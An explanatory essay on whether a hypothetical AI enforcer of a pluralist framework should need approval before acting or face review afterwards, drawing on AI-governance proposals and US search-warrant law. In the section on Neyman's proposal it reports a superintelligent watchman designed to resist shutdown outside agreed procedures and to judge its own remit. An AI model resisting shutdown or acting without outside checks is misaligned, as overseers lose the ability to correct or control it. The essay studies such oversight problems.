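# Prior Authorization or Later Review for an AI That Enforces a Pluralist Framework

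## What is an AI enforcer of a pluralist framework, and how could it be checked?

A pluralist framework is a short set of shared limits within which communities may live by very different rules. One community might hold all property in common and pray five times a day, while its neighbour has no religion and lets its members do nearly anything. The framework would forbid only a few things, such as attacking another community or holding members who want to leave. An AI enforcer of the framework is a hypothetical AI system that would detect and stop breaches of these limits and have no say over anything else. Anything the enforcer does inside a community without that community's consent counts as an intervention, such as inspecting its files, blocking its shipments or taking people away.

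Several writers expect AI to become so powerful that a small group could do catastrophic damage with it. They have proposed an AI enforcer to guard against this and otherwise leave people free to live as they choose. But an enforcer strong enough to overpower any community could also overpower the wrong one, so somebody has to check it. An independent body could authorize each intervention beforehand or review it afterwards. These writers describe the enforcer's duties in some detail but have written very little about this choice.

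### Nozick's minimal state

Classical liberals used the name "night-watchman state" for a government that protects its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known modern defence of it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called it the minimal state, and argued that it is legitimate and that any more extensive state violates people's rights, for instance by forcing some citizens to help others. According to the reference article *Minimal State*, it still counts as a state because it has a monopoly of legitimate force in its territory, or close to one, and protects everyone there, including people who pay it nothing.

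The last part of the book describes what could develop within such a state. Because people differ in temperament, values and the kind of life they want, Nozick doubts that any one community would be best for all of them. He proposes a "framework" of many communities, which people may enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He gives a central authority the tasks of stopping communities from invading one another, settling disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforcing each individual's right to leave.

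Nozick saw that the right to leave would cause problems. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they stay. A member who wants to leave may also owe the others something. She may have promised to use her skills at home in return for an education they paid for, or have a family she would be abandoning, or face punishment for an offence. Children are a harder case, because Nozick thinks they must somehow learn what other communities exist, while their own community may think it important that they don't.

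Nozick also asks how anyone could ensure that the central authority does what it should and nothing more, but says he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and on checks and balances. An earlier chapter is relevant, however. There he argues that punishing someone on the basis of an unreliable procedure is wrong even if the person is guilty. The punisher has imposed a risk, as someone who plays Russian roulette on another person does even when the gun does not fire. Nozick's principle is roughly that if an act would violate a person's rights unless some condition holds, nobody may do it without first ascertaining, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds.

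The principle forbids an enforcer from breaking into a community on poor evidence, even if its suspicion happens to be true, but it does not require anyone else to assess that evidence. Nozick comes closer to an outside check when he discusses protective agencies, the private firms from which, in his account, a state would grow. An agency may stop others from punishing its client until it has investigated whether he is guilty, though it may then owe them compensation for the delay. But a dominant agency judges its own procedures to be reliable, nobody can overrule it, and its strength makes it, in Nozick's words, "the ultimate enforcer and the ultimate judge" for its own clients. Anarchists raise this objection to every state. As an introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2023) explains, people whose protector is a monopoly have no recourse if it violates their rights.

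### Proposals to give the job to an AI

In August 2022 the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple suggested a "night watchman Singleton". A singleton, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is a single agent with the final say over the whole world. Dalrymple's would do nothing except ensure a baseline of security for its citizens, who might include AIs as well as humans. Everyone could then have an AI of their own, because the watchman would keep them from going to war.

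He also sketched what the system should aim at. Take each citizen and ask how far anyone has violated that citizen's boundaries, and how far the citizen falls short of a baseline share of natural resources. Each answer is zero at best and negative otherwise. The system's score is the lowest figure among all the citizens:

score = min over all citizens *i* of min(*b*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ), with *b*ᵢ ≤ 0 and *r*ᵢ ≤ 0,

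where *b* stands for boundaries and *r* for resources. Because only the worst case counts, the system cannot make up for an injury to one person with benefits to a million others, and it gains nothing by improving lives that are already at the baseline. In a later message Dalrymple wrote that a watchman should defend the boundaries of aggressors too, which would give it a reason to use no more force than it needs. All of this restraint sits inside the system's own goal. The sketch has no outside body that approves an intervention or reviews one, although Dalrymple accepted that a single failure of the watchman would be fatal.

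Eric Neyman (2025), who works on aligning AI with human intentions, independently arrived at a similar idea in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. Neyman imagines that the United States and China are racing to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI that far exceeds human abilities, that war looks possible, and that engineers have more or less learned to make AI trustworthy. The leading powers would then build one ASI together to keep the peace. It would prevent invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, stop or audit rival superintelligences, and resist any attempt to shut it down outside procedures agreed in advance. Its other duties would include blocking premature claims to outer space and extortion in negotiations between countries. National governments would still handle ordinary crimes, including murder.

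Neyman illustrates an intervention with a hypothetical Russian invasion of Poland. The watchman sees the preparations and warns Russia that it cannot succeed. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring anyone. No one else has to agree to the intervention at any point in this example.

Elsewhere in the post, Neyman calls for a process to resolve ambiguities in the watchman's rules, as courts do when they interpret statutes. He suggests a panel of humans, of AIs, or of humans with AI help. Such a panel could check interventions if the watchman had to consult it first, or if a community could complain to it afterwards, but Neyman does not propose using it to review individual acts in either way. He also suggests that the ASI might simulate a panel of people and follow whatever they would agree on. This would hardly be independent review, since the enforcer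 would run the simulation itself. Neyman would let the major powers amend the watchman's duties or retire it by consensus, but the watchman would still decide how to apply the rules in each case.

Neyman's closest proposal to a check on each act is an optional modification modeled on the three branches of the US government. One AI system decides what to do to keep the peace, another verifies that the action falls within the watchman's remit, and another carries it out. This order suggests that verification comes before the act, but Neyman does not say so. He also does not say who would build and run the verifying system, or what would happen if it rejected an action. One commenter on the post raised this worry by asking who watches the watchman.

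The most ambitious version is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Neyman was visiting when he worked out his own proposal. The idea appears in a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Every probe sent to settle another star system would have to carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman. There, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage over the colony, audit how the colonists used computing power and other resources, and stop any further probe that did not carry a copy of the nightwatchman. It would enforce a universal code with three main parts: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves as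 they liked.

Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be so reliable that the expected number of failures, over all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. The human input it describes consists of policy updates to the code, which "legitimate authorities" would send, for example after a vote to add a prohibition. The essay acknowledges that it leaves most questions about such votes unanswered. No one in the scheme approves individual interventions or hears complaints about them. The main protection is technical proof that the system can do nothing beyond its narrow remit, and Forethought would probably oppose the nightwatchmen if such strong guarantees turned out to be impossible.

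Of the three proposals, only Neyman's includes anything like a review of single interventions, and he gives it a few sentences. This is understandable in sketches written mainly to consider whether the world needs such a system at all. But all three rely on the enforcer to judge its own remit correctly, and an independent check is meant for the cases where it does not.

### Permission first, or review afterwards

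Suppose four hundred people live in a closed settlement under strict religious rules. A woman who has left tells the enforcer that others want to leave but can't, because the elders keep their identity papers and post men at the gate. The enforcer could inspect the settlement's records, such as messages and gate logs. It could enter and speak to members away from the elders. Or it could remove people, perhaps including children whose parents want to stay.

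The example follows Nozick, who gives the central authority the task of enforcing the right to leave. Dalrymple's watchman guards every citizen's boundaries, so it would presumably act here too. Neyman's watchman would probably leave the matter to the national police, and a settlement of this size is far smaller than anything Forethought's code covers.

Prior authorization, which lawyers also call ex ante review, means that the enforcer must get permission from an independent body before it acts. It would bring the woman's testimony to that body, say which records it wants or which building it means to enter, and wait for an answer. Later review, or ex post review, means that the enforcer acts on its own judgment and an independent body examines the act afterward. That body might order the enforcer to return what it took, award compensation to the settlement, or narrow the enforcer's powers.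 In both cases, the body is independent if the enforcer does not control it and cannot ignore its ruling. The two kinds of review can also be combined. In an emergency, the enforcer might be allowed to enter at once if it seeks approval within a fixed time.

The same Latin labels also serve for a different distinction, and the two are easy to confuse. Enforcement itself can come before a violation, to prevent it, or after, to punish it. Forethought uses "ex post" in this sense. If one civilisation conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years, and if someone destroys the universe there will be nobody left to punish them. Forethought concludes that nightwatchmen must prevent violations before they occur. That is a claim about the timing of the enforcer's act relative to the violator's. Whether anyone checks the enforcer before or after it acts is a separate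 matter, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Permission first | Review later |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer acts to prevent a breach** | It shows the body signs that the elders plan to lock the gate, gets permission, and disables the locks. | It disables the locks at once, and the body examines its reasons afterwards. |
| **Enforcer acts after a breach** | It shows the body evidence that the elders are holding members, gets permission, and frees them. | It frees the members at once, and the body examines the raid afterwards. |

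Forethought's argument supports the upper row of the table but gives no reason to prefer either column. Its premise about distance does limit how either check could work. If a galactic capital is too far away to punish an aggressor, it is also too far away to sign a permit or hear an appeal. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the length of a voyage from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Any reviewer for a nightwatchman in another galaxy would have to be local. In the closed settlement, a reviewer could answer within hours.

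Prevention also makes later review harder. If the enforcer frees people whom the elders have locked up, a reviewer can look for the locks and talk to the people. If it disables the locks before anyone has used them, the reviewer has only a forecast that the elders would have used them, which the elders can deny.

### Wrongful interventions and missed violations

An enforcer can fail in two ways. A wrongful intervention is one the framework did not justify. In the settlement, the woman may be lying or mistaken. The papers may be in a safe because their owners asked for it, and the men at the gate may be there to keep thieves out. The enforcer would then have searched a peaceful community and, in the worst case, split up families. A missed violation is a real breach that the enforcer stops too late or not at all. If the woman is right, the elders may burn the gate logs and move the people who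 wanted to leave while the enforcer hesitates or waits for permission.

An enforcer can easily avoid either error if it ignores the other. It would make no wrongful interventions if it never intervened, and it would miss little if it acted on every rumour. The case for prior authorization is that a second opinion will stop some wrongful interventions, though it will also cause delay and some mistaken refusals. The case for later review is that the enforcer can act quickly but will be careful because it expects to be examined. Both cases depend on how people and institutions behave, and either could be wrong. Prior authorization only adds delay if the authorizing body approves everything, and later review will not make anyone careful if it has no consequences.

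How much each error matters depends on what is at stake. Forethought would tolerate surveillance that lets a few colonists evade taxes, but wants extremely robust surveillance against false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy all matter in a bubble growing at the speed of light. Wrongly reading a gate log also does far less harm than wrongly taking a child from its parents. The right check may therefore differ from one act to the next, even within one settlement.

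Even a very accurate enforcer would need a check. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that perfect enforcement by AI agents would obstruct legal reform, and that AI enforcement would give unprecedented legal power to the humans who control the agents. An AI that made no mistakes about the closed settlement could still enforce a bad rule, or serve whoever had gained control of the AI.

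Nobody has built an AI enforcer, so there is no record of how one behaves under either check. The evidence comes from human institutions: the judges who issue search warrants, the secret US court that rules on foreign-intelligence surveillance, the bodies that approve a whole surveillance programme and inspect individual acts later, and the authorities that have raided religious communities much like the settlement above. In all of them, humans ask for permission, grant it and review what happened. Evidence about police officers and judges may not apply to an AI enforcer, which might work far faster and have many identical copies that make the same mistake at once.

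## Why do courts require permission before a search?

The search warrant is the most familiar kind of prior authorization. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and sets the conditions for a warrant, which is a judge's written permission for a specified search or seizure. A warrant requires probable cause, supported by an oath or affirmation, and must specifically describe the place to search and the people or things to seize. From this the Supreme Court has built a general rule that police need a warrant before they search, with many exceptions. Defenders of the rule give several reasons for it, and each depends on different assumptions about the police and the judge.

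### From affidavit to return

Suppose the woman who left the closed settlement goes to an ordinary detective, who wants the gate logs and identity papers as evidence of unlawful imprisonment. The detective begins with an affidavit, a written statement of facts under oath. Bowman (2013) explains in *Full Disclosure* that it must contain enough detail for the magistrate to evaluate the matter independently rather than just ratify the officer's conclusion. "The elders are holding people" would not be enough, but an account of what the woman saw at the gate and on which day, along with anything that confirms her story, might be.

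The facts have to amount to probable cause, a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Nobody has put a number on this. In 1983 four justices wrote that the police need not show that they are more likely to be right than wrong. Lower courts have repeated the statement ever since, although a majority of the Supreme Court has never adopted it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr thinks the vagueness is useful. An affidavit gives limited information, and he argues that judges who had to work out a percentage would treat the affidavit as complete and stop asking what was missing.

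The warrant must also say where the police may look and what they may take. A warrant for "the settlement's records" would probably be too broad. One for "the gate logs from January to March, and identity documents in the office safe" is specific and gives the officers no right to read letters in the dormitories.

The detective takes the application to a magistrate, a judicial officer with no part in the investigation. The magistrate hears only from the police, in what is called an ex parte hearing, because elders who knew about the search could burn the logs first. Magistrates do not have to be lawyers, and in some places officers can reach them by telephone or video call, so this step can be quick.

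If the magistrate signs the warrant, the police carry out the search. Under the federal rules they have at most fourteen days to do so, must normally search in the daytime, and must leave a copy of the warrant and a receipt for what they take. The officer then returns the warrant to the court with an inventory of the seized property, so that the court has a record if anyone later contests the search.

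Police who skip this procedure risk losing the evidence, since a defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude it. But the law excuses them in emergencies and many other situations, and most searches happen without a warrant. In *Taking Warrants Seriously*, Bar-Gill and Friedman (2012) estimate that there are about 8.6 million searches a year in the United States, not counting arrests, and fewer than 100,000 warrants. Both figures are rough because they are extrapolated from a few cities. If they are roughly right, judges approve about one search in a hundred beforehand.

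### An outsider decides, before the harm

*Johnson v. United States* (1948) is the classic statement of the case for warrants. Police in Seattle followed a tip to a hotel, smelled burning opium outside a room, entered without a warrant, arrested the woman inside and found opium. The Supreme Court reversed her conviction, although the smell might well have persuaded a magistrate to issue a warrant. Nobody was fleeing, and the officers could have asked for one. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the Fourth Amendment lets the police rely on ordinary inferences from evidence, but that those inferences should be drawn by a neutral magistrate rather than by an officer engaged in the "competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime."

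Jackson's point is about incentives. A detective's job is to solve crimes, and an unnecessary search does the detective little harm, while a magistrate gains nothing from a successful search. There is some evidence that police who judge for themselves overreach. In a 2004 study cited by Bar-Gill and Friedman, Gould and Mastrofski observed officers at work in an American city and judged about 30 percent of their searches unconstitutional, even after giving the police the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. None of the 115 searches had a warrant.

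The magistrate also decides before the search can harm anyone. Bar-Gill and Friedman point out that the law requires advance permission in other fields where a later penalty would be too weak. Doctors need licences, builders need permits, and a company must get a new drug approved before selling it, partly because the company might be unable to pay for all the harm a dangerous drug did. Later penalties are also weak for wrongful searches, because the harm is hard to express in money and officers rarely pay damages themselves.

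All this assumes that the reviewer is more trustworthy than the enforcer, at least in judging whether the evidence is good enough, but some reviewers aren't. Kerr's *Magistrate issues arrest warrants for 17 years* discusses *State v. Hoffman*, a 2014 Ohio case involving arrest warrants for minor offences. The magistrate had handled requests for such warrants for 17 years, and testified to not knowing what probable cause was and never having made a decision about it. Officers would declare that the suspect had committed an offence, and the magistrate would issue the warrant.

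Bar-Gill and Friedman expect higher courts to keep magistrates careful, because magistrates dislike being overruled. That check has weakened since *United States v. Leon* (1984), which generally lets prosecutors use evidence from a faulty warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith. Defendants therefore gain much less by attacking a warrant. For *In the Absence of Scrutiny* (2013), Gulati, Knight and Levi interviewed about thirty federal magistrate judges to learn how they decide on probable cause now that so few defendants challenge their decisions. Police in some places can also choose which magistrate to approach. Bar-Gill and Friedman would assign magistrates at random, as most federal courts already do with judges in ordinary cases.

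A reviewer can be useful without having better judgment than the enforcer, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose an officer acting alone would go ahead with one in five baseless searches and drop one in five justified ones. If a magistrate with the same error rates, whose errors are independent of the officer's, also had to approve each search, only 4 percent of baseless searches would go ahead, down from 20 percent. But the share of justified searches that never happened would rise from 20 to 36 percent, so more violations would be missed. Real cases are less favourable than this, because the magistrate normally knows only what the officer has put in the affidavit, and an error there will mislead them both.

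### Reasons before results

The legal scholar William Stuntz gave a different argument in *Warrants and Fourth Amendment Remedies* (1991), that the essential feature of a warrant is its timing. A magistrate decides whether a search is lawful before anyone knows what the police will find, while a trial judge who is asked to exclude evidence already knows what they found.

Knowing what a search found can distort an officer's account of the reasons for it. An officer who has found drugs can describe earlier suspicions so that they point to drugs, whereas an officer applying for a warrant cannot fit the story to what the search will find. Even honest officers can be affected. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) reviews psychological research showing that people who learn how an event turned out tend to think they could have predicted it, and may even misremember what they did predict.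 People also produce reasons for their choices afterwards and sincerely believe them.

Judges may have the same hindsight bias. They must decide what an officer had reason to believe at the time of the search, and finding a bag of drugs can make almost any suspicion look well founded. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports three experiments that tested this with 900 state and federal judges. Some judges ruled on probable cause before a hypothetical search, and others ruled after it.

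An earlier experiment by the same three researchers shows how such a test works. Judges read about an officer on patrol outside a rock concert who sees a nervous, well-dressed man fiddle with something in the trunk of a BMW and then go in to the show. Half an hour later the officer walks over to close one of the car's windows, which is down, and smells what he takes to be burnt methamphetamine, which he remembers from a training session several years before. He sees eye drops, a map and empty beer cans, but no drugs. One group of judges had to decide whether to issue a warrant by telephone to search the trunk. The other group read that the officer had searched it without a warrant, as the law allows with cars if there is probable cause, and had found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used that evening to murder a drug dealer. These judges had to decide whether to admit the evidence.

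Of the 46 judges who did not know the outcome, 11 (24 percent) would have issued the warrant. Of the 47 who did know, 13 (28 percent) admitted the evidence. This gap could easily be due to chance, but with so few judges the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. The researchers calculated an 87 percent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 20 percent chance of detecting one of 10 points.

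The larger study makes that excuse less plausible. The 900 judges also ruled in much the same way before and after the search, which surprised the researchers. Knowing the outcome did change the judges' estimates of how likely the search had been to succeed, so they showed hindsight bias, but it didn't affect their rulings.

Judges are not generally immune to hindsight bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* found it in judges' rulings on negligence in a criminal case. In the same series of tests as the BMW case, judges also had trouble ignoring other information. In a rape trial scenario, 27 of the 55 judges who heard nothing about the complainant's sexual history (49 percent) convicted the defendant, compared with 7 of the 35 who heard about it and ruled it inadmissible (20 percent).

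The researchers suggest that probable cause is different because judges may use rules of thumb for common situations, for instance that an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs is not enough. The outcome of one search would not change a rule like that. If this is the explanation, the result may not carry over to people who review interventions under a new pluralist framework, since they would have no familiar cases from which to form such rules, though nobody has tested this.

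It is also debatable whether a reviewer should ignore results. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that outcomes can be evidence about the quality of a decision, because bad outcomes are sometimes a sign of bad decision-making. One fruitless search proves very little, since a fair probability leaves room for being wrong, but a long run of them proves more. Bar-Gill and Friedman also use results in this way. Police found something in nearly 90 percent of searches with a warrant in one older study, but in only about 10 to 20 percent of searches during traffic stops. Some of the difference arises because police seek warrants when they already expect to find something. One officer searched about a hundred buses in a year, delaying thousands of passengers, and made seven arrests. A magistrate who sees one application at a time cannot notice a pattern like this, but a reviewer with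 a year of results can.

Stuntz's argument is therefore strongest when the result of a single act would mislead a reviewer more than inform them, and weaker when the reviewer looks at many acts together. A dated statement of reasons would prevent the officer from changing their story, whether or not anyone had to approve the statement.

### Having to write the reasons down

Bar-Gill and Friedman think that having to write down reasons may be as important as the magistrate's review, perhaps more. An officer who has to justify a search to someone else will drop some searches without applying for a warrant.

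This can happen through plain calculation. Suppose the strength of each application is scored from zero to ten, and the most lenient magistrate approves anything above two while the strictest approves nothing below eight. An officer who can choose the magistrate will go to the most lenient one and needs a score just above two, but an officer who doesn't know who will get the application has a reason to aim higher. How much higher depends on what the officer loses if the application is refused. An officer who loses nothing may still send in applications barely above two, while one who loses a great deal may give up on searches that were justified.

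Requiring permission can also help by making police reflect. Under pressure, they may do things that seem sensible until they have to explain them. Bar-Gill and Friedman cite experiments from psychology and economics in which parties to a lawsuit who had to argue the other side's case became less biased towards their own and more likely to settle. Other studies found that people who must justify a decision put more thought into it. The effect is not reliable, because people who are already committed to a position tend to spend the effort defending it.

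The best field evidence in the article comes from Pittsburgh. Under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform the police, officers had to record where each search took place, on what basis, whom they searched and what they looked at. Anyone who consented to a search had to sign a form explaining the right to refuse. Supervisors and officers told the decree's evaluators that officers had become hesitant to search. Pittsburgh recorded 0.006 searches per resident, while Los Angeles recorded 0.053, almost nine times as many. San Diego recorded 0.0126 from traffic stops alone. Crime in Pittsburgh stayed level or kept falling, and police morale did not suffer. The share of serious crimes that the police solved fell at first but recovered by the end of the decree.

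Bar-Gill and Friedman find the Pittsburgh case so telling because no magistrate was involved, but it supports them less firmly than it may seem to. Their introduction describes a fairly dramatic drop in searches, while their figures compare different cities, not Pittsburgh before and after the decree. They acknowledge that Los Angeles may search more than most places and that Pittsburgh officers may have left some searches unrecorded. Los Angeles was also collecting data on its searches under a consent decree, so record-keeping alone cannot explain the gap. The amount of detail or the signed consent forms may have made the difference, or the cities may differ in other ways. Nobody knows, either, whether the searches that Pittsburgh officers gave up were the unjustified ones.

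Requiring officers to report their stops does not always prevent unlawful ones. When state investigators audited New York officers' reports of street stops, 15 percent of the stops lacked legal grounds even as the officers described them, and another 24 percent of the reports had too little information to tell. An officer fills in the form after the stop, so it can prevent unlawful stops only by making the officer more careful the next time.

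The argument from writing therefore assumes that the enforcer can still change its mind while drafting its reasons, and that giving bad reasons would harm or embarrass it.

Bar-Gill and Friedman would keep later review, but they argue that a firm warrant rule would make its penalties work better. In their example, police can take more or less care, on a scale of one to nine, and a court penalizes anyone below some line. If the line could be anywhere from one to nine, each extra unit of care lowers the officer's chance of a penalty by 12.5 percentage points, which is worth 12.5 to the officer if the penalty is 100. If the officer knows that the line is between four and six, each extra unit in that range lowers the chance by 50 points and is worth 50. The clearer rule has the same effect as a penalty four times as large. Whether an officer had a warrant is usually a clearer question than whether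 the search was reasonable.

### Police who plant evidence

The officers discussed so far have been overeager or forgetful, but others are dishonest. Many economists of law would scrap the warrant rule, let police search whenever it is reasonable, and make them pay damages when it is not. Dharmapala and Miceli (2012), in *Search, Seizure and (False?) Arrest*, argue that this proposal assumes police want to find the truth. They built a game-theoretic model in which some officers do not.

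The officers in the model care only about convictions and effort, and a conviction is worth 1 to them. An investigation takes some effort and produces probable cause against a suspect with probability φ. A real search of that suspect finds decisive evidence with probability *g*. A fraction β of officers, the bad type, are also willing to plant evidence, which takes no more effort than a real search. The court cannot tell the two types apart. It convicts if the chance that the defendant is guilty exceeds a threshold *q*, which is above one half.

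Without a warrant rule, a bad officer has no reason to investigate. He picks someone, plants the evidence and makes an arrest every time, while an honest officer makes an arrest only with probability φ*g*. The model assumes that a person whom the bad officer picks is guilty by chance with the same probability, φ*g*. The court can then work out what share of defendants are guilty:

guilty share = φ*g* / [(1 − β)φ*g* + β]

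A warrant rule changes the last term. A bad officer must now show a magistrate probable cause, so he has to investigate, and he can plant evidence only on a suspect against whom the investigation has produced something:

guilty share = φ*g* / [(1 − β)φ*g* + βφ]

Dharmapala and Miceli give only the algebra, so the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 officers, 50 are bad, so β is 0.05. The example also sets φ at 0.4 and *g* at 0.6.

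| | No warrant rule | Warrant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests by honest officers (all guilty) | 228 | 228 |
| Arrests by bad officers | 50 | 20 |
| Guilty people among the bad officers' arrests | 12 | 12 |
| Innocent people framed | 38 | 8 |
| Guilty share of all defendants | 86% | 97% |

Bad officers still plant evidence whenever they can, but they can no longer frame anyone they choose. The number of innocent defendants falls from 38 to 8, and no guilty defendant escapes. If the court requires 80 percent certainty, it convicts everybody with or without the warrant rule. If it requires 90 percent, it can convict with the rule, but without the rule it has to acquit everybody, and the police have no reason to bring cases.

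In the model, the threat of damages does not deter police from planting evidence. Suppose there is no warrant rule and all 278 defendants sue. Police planted evidence on 50 of them, or 18 percent. A civil court that needs better than even odds will find for the officer every time because it cannot tell which 50 they are, so no bad officer ever pays damages, however high they are. The criminal court and the civil court look at the same evidence. If it is convincing enough to convict the defendant, it usually makes a frame-up look unlikely. If frame-ups were so common that the civil court would award damages, the criminal court would already be acquitting, and a bad officer would gain nothing by planting evidence. Criminal charges against the officer require still stronger proof, so they add no deterrence either.

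Real courts sometimes discover that evidence was planted. In Dallas, authorities dropped cases and investigated officers after the "cocaine" in evidence turned out to be fake. Dharmapala and Miceli allow that a surprise discovery like this can lead to a successful prosecution, but their result applies to planting that nobody uncovers.

The warrant rule does even better in one version of the model, where bad officers are also poor detectives, so a real investigation takes them more effort than a conviction is worth. They give up, and every remaining defendant is guilty. The magistrate then needs only to check that an investigation took place, without judging the evidence.

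The model's warrant rule is less effective against an officer who wants to harass people and doesn't care about convicting them. He could search without a warrant, since losing the evidence wouldn't matter to him. Damages may deter him, and Dharmapala and Miceli note that a legal system could combine them with a warrant rule.

Their result also depends on the magistrate, who in the main model can verify whether the police really found probable cause and never colludes with them. If magistrates signed everything, or could not detect a false affidavit, the warrant rule would achieve no more than damages do. Dharmapala and Miceli think that some ability to check and some independence are enough for their basic conclusion. It is less clear how much a magistrate can check from an affidavit. Bowman describes a search in which a 92-year-old woman was killed. The police had a warrant based on a criminal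 informant's tip and a drug purchase that supposedly confirmed it, but they had made up the purchase. To discover this beforehand, the magistrate would have had to question the informant or ask for some record of the purchase, not just read the officers' sworn account.

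## Why do some scholars prefer review after the fact?

A magistrate who has only an officer's sworn statement will miss some lies and many honest mistakes. Several legal scholars therefore side with the economists who would replace the warrant rule with damages. Courts would then do most of their checking after the search, when the people searched can respond.

A later hearing can draw on more evidence. Before a search of the closed settlement, the magistrate knows only what the woman told the detective. Afterwards the elders can call the men from the gate to testify, along with members who asked the elders to keep their identity papers in the safe. The court can also examine how the officers behaved. And it spends time only on searches that somebody complains about, while a magistrate has to read every application.

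### The warrant as a shield

*Fourth Amendment First Principles* (Amar, 1994) makes the best-known case for later review. Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, starts from the text of the Fourth Amendment, which sets conditions for warrants but does not require police to get one. He reads the conditions as a restriction on warrants, which the framers distrusted.

Their distrust came largely from a famous English case. In 1763 John Wilkes, a member of Parliament, published an anonymous attack on George III and his ministers. A secretary of state, Lord Halifax, responded with a warrant that named no suspects and left his men to decide whom to arrest. They broke into Wilkes's house, seized his private papers and locked him in the Tower of London. Wilkes and some of the fifty or so other targets sued, and juries awarded them large sums. Halifax had to pay Wilkes £4,000. A journeyman printer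 received £300, although the judge thought £20 might have been enough for the injury alone.

The officials had tried to use their warrant as a defence. At common law, a lawful warrant would have protected them completely from a suit for trespass. If an officer searched without a warrant and found stolen goods, that was apparently a full defence. If he found nothing, he might have to convince a jury that he had acted reasonably, or else pay damages. Officers therefore wanted warrants, which Amar calls "friends of the searcher, not the searched." A warrant moved the decision from a jury that heard both sides to a single official who heard only the officer's. That official was on the government's payroll, and officers could choose one who was likely to sign.

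Amar also thinks that a strict warrant rule undermines itself. Nobody wants police to apply for a warrant while they chase a robber, or before each passenger walks through an airport metal detector, so courts that profess a general rule must make exceptions or decide that an intrusion is not really a "search." *The Practical Mandates of the Fourth Amendment* (Lammon, 2007), which defends warrants, describes a case in which police walked around a locked farm gate with a "No Trespassing" sign and found marijuana more than a mile from the farmhouse. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search. Yet when Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked people to rate the intrusiveness of fifty kinds of investigation from 0 to 100, the search of an open field averaged about 57, higher than a police pat-down, which does count as a search.

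Amar expects that judges would define "search" more broadly if they had to decide only whether an intrusion was reasonable. Requiring an enforcer to get permission before it "entered" a settlement could similarly encourage a narrow definition of entry. Its operators would have a reason to argue that flying a drone over the rooftops was not entry.

### What is disputed in the history

Both sides agree that a valid warrant protected the officer who carried it, but they disagree about officers without one. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, gives the usual account, in which a royal agent who broke into a house without a valid warrant was no longer acting for the king and was simply a trespasser. On that account, an officer needed a warrant to enter a house lawfully. Amar sees the warrant as more like insurance, which an officer could do without if he was prepared to face a jury.

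Amar's evidence is stronger for arrests and ships than for homes. He cites early decisions from Pennsylvania, New Hampshire and Massachusetts that rejected an implied warrant requirement, but three of the four leading ones concern arrests and the fourth a seizure of liquor. The session of Congress that adopted the Fourth Amendment in 1789 also let naval inspectors search ships without a warrant, but the same statute provided for warrants to search houses, stores and other buildings. Amar correctly points out that the statute did not require officers to get these warrants, but an officer who could get one had little reason to search without it.

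Scholars also disagree about how much weight to give the Fourth Amendment's final wording. In one common account, the House of Representatives voted that wording down, and Congressman Egbert Benson, who chaired the committee on style, put it back without anyone noticing. If so, the lack of an explicit warrant requirement may be an accident. Amar thinks the House reporter may have recorded the vote wrongly, as he did on other occasions. He adds that an accident in Congress could not explain why the state constitutions also had no such requirement.

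*Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites David Sklansky, who wrote in 2000 that people now defend the warrant requirement for pragmatic reasons rather than out of fidelity to tradition. It contrasts him with Laura Donohue, who wrote in 2016 that the founders did not let the government intrude on the home without sufficient cause.

Carol Steiker, replying to Amar in the *Harvard Law Review*, raised an objection that would hold even if he had the history right. The framers knew constables and watchmen, she argued, whereas a modern police force is closer to the standing armies they feared. Amar accepted the comparison but answered that criminals may be better organized now too.

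### Posner's test

Richard Posner, an economist of law who became a federal appeals judge, reached a similar conclusion in 1981 without relying on history. Dharmapala and Miceli put his test in a formula. Let *B* be the harm to the privacy of the person searched, *p* the probability that the search will find evidence decisive for a conviction, and *L* the loss to society if the guilty person goes free. A search is reasonable if

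*B* < *p* × *L*.

The formula comes from the law of accidents. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if he skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm from the accident it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that accident. Posner would have courts judge searches the same way. If police knew they would have to pay for searches that failed the test, they would have a reason to do the calculation before searching.

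Probable cause works differently, because it depends on the strength of the evidence alone. If it means "more likely than not", the police need *p* to be above 0.5 whatever the search involves. Under Posner's test they need *p* to be above *B*/*L*, which may be much lower or much higher. Two searches of the closed settlement, with invented numbers, show how the standards can disagree in both directions:

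| Search | *B* | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | Posner's test | Probable cause, if above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the gate logs | 10 | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | Search | Don't search |
| Wake and question everyone in the dormitories | 150 | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | Don't search | Search |

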